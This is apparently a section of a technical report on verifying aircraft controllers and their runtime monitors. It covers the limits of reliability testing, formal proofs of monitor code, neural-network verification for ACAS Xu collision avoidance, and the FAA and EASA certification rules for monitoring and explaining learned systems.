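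The simulations also reproduce any errors in the system's model of the world. If the model leaves out icing, none of the 100 simulated flights will encounter ice, and the drone will report high confidence as it heads into freezing cloud.

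## Verifying controllers and their monitors before flight

A hundred simulated flights are far too few to show that a system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No practical amount of testing is enough, so engineers also rely on the system's design and on mathematical proof.

### How much testing one in a billion requires

Suppose a controller fails at random at a constant rate λ. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a controller with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

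*t* = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

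A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times real-time speed, would complete three billion flight hours in about three and a half years. But the result would apply only to the simulated conditions and would depend on how often the simulator produced rare events such as two frozen vanes.

Testing can support more modest claims. Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten test rigs could complete in about four months. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" reliability levels can be justified scientifically.

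Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, nevertheless propose to certify neural networks to 10⁻⁹ by sampling. Their tools slightly alter many inputs, estimate how often the network then gives a wrong answer, and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the true failure rate. If *p* is the true rate and *p̂* the average over *n* independent samples, then

P(*p* ≥ *p̂* + ε) ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²).

If no failures are observed, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε = 10⁻⁹ requires *n* = ln 20/(2ε²), or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples, under Hoeffding's inequality. The exact calculation for a test without failures requires only about three billion. At a million samples a second, the first test would take 47,000 years and the second 50 minutes. Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples because it has to hold for any failure rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation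 is much larger. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative.

Error rates per sample must also be converted to rates per flight hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one wrong answer could cause an accident, the error rate would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ per image to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

### When a monitor multiplies safety

A monitor seems to make the target easier to reach. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses one failure in 100,000. If the two fail independently, undetected failures occur 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

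But a common-cause failure, such as a blocked pitot tube, can defeat both. If a fraction β of the controller's failures also disables the monitor, and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of the rest, the rate of undetected failures is

λ(β + (1 − β)*m*).

| Controller failures that also disable the monitor | Undetected failures per hour | With a monitor that misses ten times fewer of the rest |
|---|---|---|
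| None | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | About 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | About 10⁻⁶ | About 10⁻⁶ |

With a 1% overlap, the rate is a thousand times too high, and a better monitor makes almost no difference.

Testing the controller and monitor together would again take too long. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one failure in 100,000 from any cause, engineers would need to observe about 300,000 controller failures without a miss. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes three billion hours. Engineers can inject artificial faults instead, but the result depends on how closely those faults resemble real ones. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Designers have to base the case for independence on the architecture, for example on the monitor having its own sensors, power supply and requirements.

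A monitor can also fail unnoticed before it is needed. If it breaks once in 100,000 hours and maintenance staff check it every 100 hours, it is broken 0.05% of the time on average. That alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ undetected failures per hour. Checking it before every two-hour flight reduces that to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### From a requirement to monitor code

In runtime verification, a program checks whether a system meets a requirement while the system runs. Engineers write the requirement in a formal language, and a compiler turns it into monitor code. The language can be a temporal logic, in which a formula can require a pilot to repeat an instruction within 30 seconds. To check that formula, the monitor only has to store each unanswered instruction and its deadline.

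Other tools use a stream language, which treats each sensor as an endless series of values and defines new series from it. NASA's Copilot is one of these. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, illustrate it with a thermostat that must turn the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures is below 18°C, and off when it is above 21°C. The requirement becomes code as follows:

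1. The sensor sends a number *b* from 0 to 255. The engineer defines a stream of temperatures, 150*b*/255 − 50.
2. The engineer defines a second stream, the average of the last five temperatures. Five starting values of 19.5 fill the gap before real readings arrive.
3. Two triggers compare the average with 18 and 21.
4. Copilot generates a program in the language C. It stores the five temperatures in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new value overwrites the oldest.

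If the first two readings are 150 and 95, the temperatures are 38.2 and 5.9 degrees. The average rises from 19.5 to 23.2, which turns the heating off, and then falls to 20.5, which triggers nothing. The program never uses more memory than it had at the start, so it can't run out during a long flight.

Scott and colleagues also wrote a Copilot monitor that warns when a drone is too close to another aircraft. Let *s* be the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and *v* its relative velocity. The time until they are closest, and their distance at that moment, are

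*t* = −(*s* · *v*)/|*v*|² and *d* = |*s* + *tv*|.

The horizontal test fails if the aircraft are already closer than a set distance, or if *d* is below that distance and *t* is between zero and a time limit. A similar test covers altitude, and the monitor warns when both fail. For example, an aircraft 3,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, closing at 100 m/s, will pass within 300 metres in 30 seconds. With limits of 1,200 metres and 35 seconds, it already fails the horizontal test.

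### Proving that the code matches

A compiler can introduce mistakes of its own. The tool that Scott and colleagues built, CopilotVerifier, generates a proof that one particular C program behaves exactly like its Copilot specification. The proof works by induction:

- The stored values match the specification at the start.
- If they match before a step, they also match after it, whatever the stored values and the new reading are.
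- At each step, the program and the specification activate the same triggers with the same values.

Together these cover every possible sequence of readings, however long. The tool breaks them into small logical goals and passes each to a solver, which searches for a counterexample. Of the thermostat's 49 goals, five concern the starting values, ten the values after a step and four the triggers. The other 30 confirm that the program never reads or writes outside its buffer. For the drone monitor, the solver took less than a second to prove that the warning occurs exactly when the specification requires it.

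The work also exposed errors in Copilot's compiler, which its developers then fixed. Some allowed unsafe use of memory. In another, the function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero in the C program but 0 in the specification.

After checking monitors with the tool, NASA's Langley Research Center flew them on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The proof covered the generated code, while the evidence that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits came from randomised tests and measurements.

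The proof has limits even as a statement about code. CopilotVerifier normally treats decimal arithmetic as a set of unknown operations. It proves that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding or division by a very small number gives a sensible result. It also relies on the C compiler and checks code compiled without optimisation, although the version used in flight may be optimised.

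A different approach makes the generated code easier for people to review. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues used the stream language RTLola to generate Rust code with comments that link each part to its specification. Reviewers still need to be careful. In the paper's example, the specification defines a bearing error as arctan(370.4/(*r* − 370.4)), where *r* is the distance in metres, but the printed code calculates 370.4/*r* − arctan(370.4). This may be only a misprint, but a proof like CopilotVerifier's would expose such a mismatch.

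### Developing flight control monitors

Monitor code can match its specification exactly and still give too many false alarms. SAE International's *Validation and Verification Process Steps for Monitors Development in Complex Flight Control* (2017), or ARP6539, is a recommended practice for checking that monitors have the right requirements and meet them. SAE published it because the industry needed a process for developing and approving monitoring algorithms, and reaffirmed it in 2022. According to Torens and colleagues, its core is an analysis of the monitor's performance, including its resistance to needless triggering and the times needed to confirm a fault and to react.

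These goals conflict. *Validation Activities for Flight Control Law Monitors* (Hübener, Arnold and colleagues) gives two requirements for when the pilot is not touching the controls. One monitor triggers if the aircraft rolls faster than 6 degrees a second, and another if it banks more than 35 degrees. Suppose a fault rolls a level aircraft at a steady 15 degrees a second, a 70-degree bank is catastrophic, and each monitor waits half a second to confirm a fault.

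| Monitor | Triggers after | Time left before 70° |
|---|---|---|
| Roll rate above 6° a second | 0.5 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Bank angle above 35° | 2.8 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

If recovery takes two seconds, the bank angle monitor triggers too late. Without the confirmation time it would trigger early enough, but a brief gust could then set it off.

Liebherr-Aerospace's *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (2024), a report to EASA, describes tests of 24 such monitors on a simulated regional jet. These monitors can detect an error in the specification of the control laws because they have their own requirements, unlike a command and monitor pair, which shares one specification.

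The engineers simulated 857 cases with a fault. The monitors together were effective against every type of fault except two, in which the high-speed or pitch protection activated wrongly. The simulated pilot rarely pulled or pushed hard enough to reveal that the aircraft wasn't responding. The project accepted a detection rate of 75% as effective, although its requirement was 100%.

Another 1,348 cases had no fault but included turbulence, abrupt manoeuvres and a gust expected once in 70,000 flight hours. Several monitors gave few or no false alarms. Most of the others needed higher thresholds or longer confirmation times, and the engineers still have to find out whether those monitors would then detect faults soon enough. For this first study, the engineers accepted up to one false alarm in 100,000 hours, a hundred times their long-term target.

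The tests assumed that all sensor inputs were correct and left out the software that checks and combines those inputs. They therefore don't cover errors like the one on Qantas flight 72, which involved a flaw in how angle-of-attack data was processed.

### Collision avoidance and neural networks

Neural networks usually have no specification as exact as a Copilot program. Collision avoidance is an exception, and it became the standard test case for proofs about neural networks.

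ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. For every state, they calculated a score for each instruction and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and gives the instruction with the highest score.

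The full tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers shrank the ACAS Xu turn table by a factor of about 180, it still exceeded 2 gigabytes, while one current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained a group of small neural networks to reproduce the scores. Each ACAS Xu network has about 300 neurons and needs very little memory. But a network only approximates the table, and near the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right" a small error can reverse the instruction.

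#### The 2017 proofs

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver for networks whose neurons calculate max(0, *x*). They used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One required a network to advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The solver proved most of the properties, but in some cases it found a counterexample or ran out of time.

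A tiny network shows how such a proof works. Suppose its output is

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1),

and engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −2 and 2. Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on. If both are off, *y* = 0. If only the first is on, *x* is at most 1 and *y* = *x*. If both are on, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The second can't be on while the first is off. The claim therefore holds for every value of *x* in the range, including values nobody tested.

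Each neuron has two cases, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

#### How far the methods have scaled

Faster methods calculate bounds instead of checking each case separately. In the tiny network, the first neuron's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so *y* must be between −1 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove that *y* never exceeds 1, but splitting the range at *x* = 1 does prove it. Below *x* = 1, the second neuron is off and *y* is at most 1. Above it, both neurons are on and *y* is exactly 1. Many newer tools combine bounds with splitting.

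The newer tool α,β-CROWN has verified image networks with millions of parameters, so Levy and Perl understate what such tools can do when they write that exact proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. But these verifications typically cover only small changes to individual images. A proof that a slight change in brightness does not alter the network's answer for one image reveals little about all the images a landing camera might take. Engineers also can't write a formula for "this image contains a runway", whereas distance, angle and speed have exact meanings in a collision avoidance network.

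### Safety nets for collision avoidance networks

When a correct table of instructions already exists, engineers can check a network against every state in it and store the right instruction wherever the network is wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested this method at the German Aerospace Center in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. In flight, the computer checks the list of stored corrections first and uses the network only if the state is not on it. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list.

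They used two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Answers the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
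| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The networks made about 7,500 errors in HCAS and 810,000 in VCAS. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on the workstation, and the collision avoidance system needs only one answer per second.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. A plain table storing only the best instruction at each grid point, in one byte, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both tables are smaller than the safety nets, so the results do not show that the method saves memory. A more compact exception list could reduce VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB. The method might save more on the full ACAS Xu, where a single subsystem would have about 1.2 billion states, but the researchers have not tried it at that scale.

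The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. Real encounters fall between them, and the computer rounds each one to the nearest point. If the 41 values for bearing are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original tables avoid this rounding by interpolating between neighbouring scores.

An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered the space between grid points. Its developers divided the space into 304,000 boxes, checked each with a fast bounding method, and sent undecided boxes to slower solvers such as Reluplex. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases, but the check covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and the moment of closest approach.

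### What a proof leaves out

A proof that code matches its specification does not reveal mistakes in the specification itself. Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024) note in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* that nearly all serious accidents involving software result from flawed requirements, not coding errors. In the RTLola example, a drone must confirm another aircraft's broadcast position with a second sensor every ten seconds. The specification checks every ten seconds whether at least one confirmation arrived in the previous ten. If confirmations arrive at 0.1 and 19.9 seconds, both checks pass, although the drone went almost 20 seconds without one. The printed rule for bearing error is also reversed, so it would raise an alarm when the error is within its limit.

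**Sensor error.** The property about an aircraft approaching from the left applies to the position the network receives, which may differ from the true one. In the requirements that Torens and colleagues used, the sensor that confirms positions may be wrong by up to 14 degrees at a distance just over one nautical mile. An aircraft 5 degrees to the left could therefore appear 9 degrees to the right, and the network could satisfy every property and still command a turn towards the other aircraft. Engineers can extend the proof to all readings within the sensor's error range, but when the other aircraft is almost straight ahead, that range includes both left and right, which may require opposite turns.

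A proof that two aircraft will stay apart depends on an accurate model of how they move. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees a second and flying at 200 feet a second, the speed in HCAS, moves about 1,910 feet to the side in 20 seconds. If the proof assumes this turn but the aircraft can manage only 2 degrees a second, perhaps because of damage, the aircraft moves about 1,340 feet, or 30% less. Models are least reliable in extreme conditions. Hübener, Luckner and Weber note that the models behind the control laws may not be accurate enough at very high angles of attack, and that designers also can't guarantee correct sensor data at abnormal attitudes.

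## Certification rules for monitoring and explanation

A mathematically sound proof can still rest on a wrong requirement or ignore sensor errors. Certification rules determine what else a manufacturer must show before an aircraft can carry passengers. These rules are detailed and binding for conventional monitors and alerts, but most of what exists for learned components is guidance or draft text.

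### Failures that nobody notices

The binding American rule on system safety for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Its European counterpart is certification specification (CS) 25.1309. The FAA revised its rule in 2024, bringing the two closely into line. Both set limits for catastrophic, hazardous and major failure conditions and have special requirements for hidden failures, which nobody notices when they happen. A broken monitor is a typical example, because the aircraft flies normally until the monitored equipment also fails.

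Designers must eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, or else minimise the time they can stay hidden. A stricter test applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that:

- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- with one failure already hidden, the chance of the catastrophe is still no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
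- the probabilities of all the hidden failures that could combine with a given visible failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, its monitor fails once in 100,000 hours, and maintenance staff check the monitor every 100 hours. The chance that the monitor is broken reaches 1 in 1,000 just before each check, so the design barely meets the third condition. It does not meet the second, because if the monitor is broken, safety then depends on the controller alone, which fails ten times as often as that condition allows. Checking the monitor more often would not help with the second condition unless it were checked before every flight. A broken monitor could then stay hidden for one flight at most, so the stricter test would not apply, although the one-in-a-billion limit still would.

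The same section covers self-explanation in its simplest form. The aircraft must give the crew information about unsafe system operating conditions in time for them to take corrective action.

### Alerts and cockpit displays

Section 25.1322 requires warnings and cautions to get the crew's attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Designers must also minimise false and nuisance alerts, and give the crew a way to silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system. On Qantas flight 72, the bad air data set off repeated false stall and overspeed warnings while the pilots were trying to work out what had happened. The rule sets no numerical limit on false alerts, so the manufacturer proposes a balance between false alarms and missed detections, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

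Section 25.1302 covers the whole cockpit. Information must be clear and unambiguous, and system behaviour that matters to the crew must be predictable. The design must also help the crew deal with their own mistakes. EASA considers the European version a valid starting point for learned components that assist a pilot, but not enough for those that share decisions with the pilot.

### The standards behind the rules

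The rules set targets but do not describe how to develop an aircraft that meets them. Manufacturers usually follow three industry standards. SAE's ARP4754B covers developing the aircraft and its systems, including how requirements flow down to each computer. ARP4761A describes the safety assessment. DO-178C covers software, and Levy and Perl point out that its assurance objectives derive from the system requirements set under ARP4754.

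ARP4761A matters most for common-cause failures, because a fault tree that multiplies probabilities is only valid if the failures are independent. It describes three ways to look for hidden connections:

- A zonal analysis examines equipment by location, for example to find two "independent" wires that run through the same bay.
- A particular risk analysis considers an outside event, such as icing, a bird strike or a burst engine, and traces everything it could damage at once.
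- A common mode analysis looks for shared designs, shared software and shared maintenance mistakes.

Two frozen angle-of-attack vanes belong in the second analysis.

### When a monitor earns a lower assurance level

A catastrophic failure condition normally requires level A development. If two independent parts would both have to go wrong to cause it, the SAE standards allow a lower level for one or both.

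| Failure condition | One part alone can cause it | Two independent parts, first option | Two independent parts, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A for one, at least C for the other | B for both |
| Hazardous | B | B for one, at least D for the other | C for both |

Under the first option, the other part may still need more than the minimum if its errors alone could cause another serious failure condition.

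DO-178C assigns a monitor the software level of the most severe failure condition that the monitored function could cause. The monitored software can then drop to the level that corresponds to merely losing the function.

If conventional software guides an aircraft to the runway in fog, a wrong position that nobody detects could be catastrophic, so without a monitor the software needs level A. If the software stops working and the pilots notice, they climb away and land elsewhere, which might count as a major failure condition. With a level A monitor that reliably turns a wrong position into a detected loss of guidance, the guidance software could be level C. But if the aircraft had no other way to land, losing the guidance could itself be catastrophic, and the software would still need level A even with the monitor.

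Moving from level A to level C reduces the number of DO-178C objectives from 71 to 62. It also reduces the number of objectives that someone other than the developer must check the software meets, from 30 to 5.

The monitor must also have enough fault coverage, meaning that it detects the faults it is meant to detect under all the necessary conditions. This requirement is demanding for the image monitors now in research. Dario and colleagues tested three on a runway network, and even combined they missed 52% of its errors.

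The last condition is independence, which means that the failure that makes the function dangerous must not also disable the monitor. If the monitor and the controller run on one processor, the system has to keep their memory and computing time separate, or a fault in the controller could corrupt the monitor. The SAE standards also distinguish two kinds of independence in development. Functional independence means that the two parts have different requirements, which protects against a mistake in either set. Item development independence means that they have different designs, usually by different teams, which protects against mistakes in implementing the requirements.

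The command and monitor channels in an Airbus computer have separately written programs but a common specification. In such a design, the separate programs can justify a lower development assurance level for each program, but the shared requirements still need the full level. Qantas flight 72 shows why, because the flaw was in an algorithm that both channels followed.

Runtime assurance, as in ASTM F3269-21, relies on the same argument, with a trusted monitor and recovery controller around an untrusted controller. EASA also applies the argument to engineering tools that use AI. If engineers fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool itself may not need qualification. For learned components in flight, though, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper initially excludes levels A and B and rules out any reduction in assurance level for items inside the learned part. A developer therefore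 can't use a neural network for a level A function, add a level A monitor and assign the network level C.

The restriction is cautious for good reason. The reduction depends on the monitor's coverage, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure coverage of unpredicted errors.

### Why learned components do not fit

DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Measuring coverage this way finds untested branches in ordinary software. In a neural network, nearly all the code consists of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single image can run almost every line, so the tests could reach full coverage and still reveal very little about the network's millions of weights.

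EASA's approach is learning assurance, which shifts much of the evidence developers must provide from the code to the data and training. Ordinary development follows a V-shaped process, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. Christensen and colleagues describe EASA's version as W-shaped, with added phases for training the model and verifying what it has learned. The developer must show that the training data represent the operational design domain (ODD) and that the model is stable throughout it, including in rare combinations of conditions.

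It is hard to show that the data leave no gaps. One method EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. But *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many dimensions. With six parameters, such as distance, bank angle and time of day, and ten intervals for each, there are a million boxes. At most 11% of them could contain an image from the public collection of about 110,000 runway images. With ten parameters, there would be ten billion boxes.

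Werner makes the related criticism that EASA sets objectives for these steps, but there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods would satisfy them.

### EASA's objectives for monitoring and recording

The first three explainability objectives in Issue 02 concern explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators. The applicant identifies who needs an explanation (EXP-01), what they need it for (EXP-02) and which methods will provide it (EXP-03). The suggested methods include saliency maps and local approximations, both of which can misrepresent how the network works. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects it to change with research.

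The next four objectives are about monitoring in flight:

| Objective | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how confident it is in its output, from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits |
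| EXP-07 | Monitor whether its confidence is within the specified limits |

Because EXP-05 specifies "range and distribution", a monitor that checked only the ranges would not satisfy the objective. It would also have missed the taped lens in the German Aerospace Center's drone tests.

None of the four specifies an acceptable rate of false alarms or missed detections, so the applicant has to derive these rates from the safety assessment. They also don't require the confidence estimate to come from outside the network. A network that gives a wrong output with high confidence could pass the check in EXP-07, which is one reason to add an independent check, such as one based on the runway's geometry.

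Developers must also renew the evidence for monitors more often than most of the paperwork. If they move an approved model to a different computer, many earlier objectives carry over, but EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply again. The same six objectives also apply again after a change of aircraft, application or development software.

EXP-08 requires the system to record what its monitors find. EXP-09 extends this to whatever people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user. EASA intends the data to help the airline monitor day-to-day safety, the developer look for drift away from the conditions assumed in training, and investigators reconstruct accidents. Only accident investigation needs a crash-protected memory. EASA often prefers a separate recorder to storing the data in the learned system.

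The recording must let investigators accurately reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. It must also show when communication between the system and the user broke down, which may require recordings of the user's voice or images of the user's actions.

For a frozen network, recording the inputs could be enough to recover the internal values too, because engineers could run the same inputs through the same model. But a camera that takes 30 one-megapixel greyscale images a second, at one byte per pixel, produces 30 megabytes a second. A typical flight data recorder receives 1,024 twelve-bit words a second, or about 1.5 kilobytes, which is about 20,000 times less. Compression would narrow the gap, but it could also remove the details that misled the network.

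### What a pilot should be told, and when

How much the user needs to know depends on the level of authority. A level 1A system, which only improves the information a pilot already gets, needs nothing beyond the existing cockpit rules. From level 1B up, the applicant must consider whether each relevant output needs an explanation (EXP-10). At level 3A, the user needs enough information to override the system when necessary. At level 3B, EASA requires no operational explanation because there is no user.

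That follows from how EASA defines a user, but it leaves out other people who might need an explanation. Garmin's Autoland, which is not a learned system in EASA's sense, informs passengers and air traffic controllers because there may be no pilot able to act. The recording objectives would still help investigators, since EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to apply at every level.

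Explanations must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), wording that the cockpit rule also uses. They must also be relevant, which EASA defines to mean that the recipient should be able to judge from the explanation whether the decision was appropriate (EXP-12). In the hypothetical diversion to airport C, a relevant explanation might include the planner's goal, the trade-off between flying time and crosswind, and the source of the wind forecast.

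For a learned system, EASA suggests adding the assumptions and context of its training to its explanations. The explanation "C is the best option" would be clear but not relevant, because the pilot could not use it to judge the decision.

EXP-13 concerns the level of detail in explanations. EASA acknowledges that a long explanation can overload a pilot in an emergency and a short one can leave the pilot without the reason. It suggests adjusting the detail to the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. Adjusting it to trust could be risky, because a pilot who trusts a system too much may accept a short explanation, which is less likely to reveal a mistake. Where the system allows customisation, users should be able to choose the level of detail (EXP-14).

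The applicant must also decide when each explanation appears (EXP-15), and users should be able to ask for more (EXP-16). For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency with only seconds to act, the explanation can come afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", since it helps them work out why a system did something.

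EXP-17 requires a valid explanation for each relevant output. Validity is the only one of EASA's five attributes of a good explanation for which Issue 02 suggests no way to show compliance. This gap is serious because an explanation can have accurate labels and still be unfaithful, as Rountree and colleagues found in simulated formation flight. An applicant could present such explanations as valid because their labels are accurate, and the objective specifies no test that would expose the problem.

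The last two objectives require that training include procedures for responding to the ODD and confidence monitors (EXP-18) and that users receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19). EXP-19 repeats the requirement in 25.1309 almost word for word, with "AI-based system" added.

### Situation representation

Issue 02 adds human-factors objectives for systems that collaborate with a pilot at level 2B. HF-01 requires the system to build its own representation of the situation, which should also help predict what will happen next. The Stanford monitor that splits a landing network's embeddings into atoms is an attempt to check one part of such a representation. HF-02 requires the system to use its representation to improve the user's awareness, without presenting everything it has measured.

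HF-03 requires a shared understanding between the system and its user. The system must also be able to change its representation when the user asks. In Autoland's first emergency, the system inferred and broadcast that the two pilots were incapacitated, although they were conscious. This kind of correction would have let them cancel the inference before the broadcast.

But the user can be wrong. If a disoriented pilot replaced an accurate altitude with a wrong one, a system that simply complied would lose the information needed to warn the pilot. Issue 02 doesn't specify whether the system's value or the user's correction should prevail. Its later objectives support challenging the user, since they require the system to detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations (HF-07) and to argue for alternatives (HF-08). A designer could keep both the measured value and the user's correction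 and display the conflict.

### From guidance to rules: NPA 2025-07 and the AI Act

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI, and opened it to comments for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The notice would turn the concept papers' approach into detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task.

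The proposal keeps much of Issue 02. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies systems by their authority, initially limits how critical they may be and does not allow them to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a model offline and install the new version through a controlled change. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. The main change is in legal status, since Issue 02 already covers every aviation sector but only as guidance, and the proposal would create a regulatory framework for all of them.

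The legal reason for the proposal is the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to certified aircraft, but Article 108 amends Europe's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take them into account. The requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. EASA presents the notice as its response to that section. Those requirements overlap considerably with Issue 02, where EXP-09 covers record-keeping and EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover much of transparency.

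The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. This is an objection to the classification itself, because level 2 lets the system make some decisions and level 3 lets it make nearly all of them. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable, and warned that an AI system at the edge of its ODD might invent an answer without disclosing that it had done so.

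EXP-05 and EXP-19 address that last concern, provided the monitor detects the edge. The demand for complete transparency is harder to meet, because Issue 02 acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough. A position paper described by African Pilot (2026) expresses a similar view to the association's and argues that AI should present options instead of directives, and that pilots must always be able to override the AI.

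The proposal was not yet law in December 2026. A second notice is due to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation, but EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* had not listed one by the end of May. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the phase of the agency's AI programme that includes this rulemaking runs until 2027. Approvals of the more autonomous systems may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects none at level 2 or 3A before 2035.

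### Proposed Issue 03

EASA is also extending its guidance while the rulemaking continues, and published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. Issue 02 covers only machine learning at levels 1 and 2. The draft adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still labelled the document "Proposed" in early December.

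According to mefby's summary, the draft describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. It is debatable whether a second machine can meet a requirement for human oversight. EASA has some discretion because aviation rules must take Article 14 into account but need not copy it.

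The draft also contains a new kind of assurance credit, which could lower a system's required assurance level by one if the system makes operations safer overall. For example, a component that normally needs level B might qualify for level C. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

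Credit for a monitor depends on containing the component's failures, whereas a net safety benefit can come from accidents prevented elsewhere, even if the component fails as often as before. That benefit could be difficult to estimate. With Auto GCAS, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works disagreed about how many of three F-22 activations had definitely saved an aircraft. The draft would let developers gather evidence by running a system on real flights in "shadow operations".

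### The American approach

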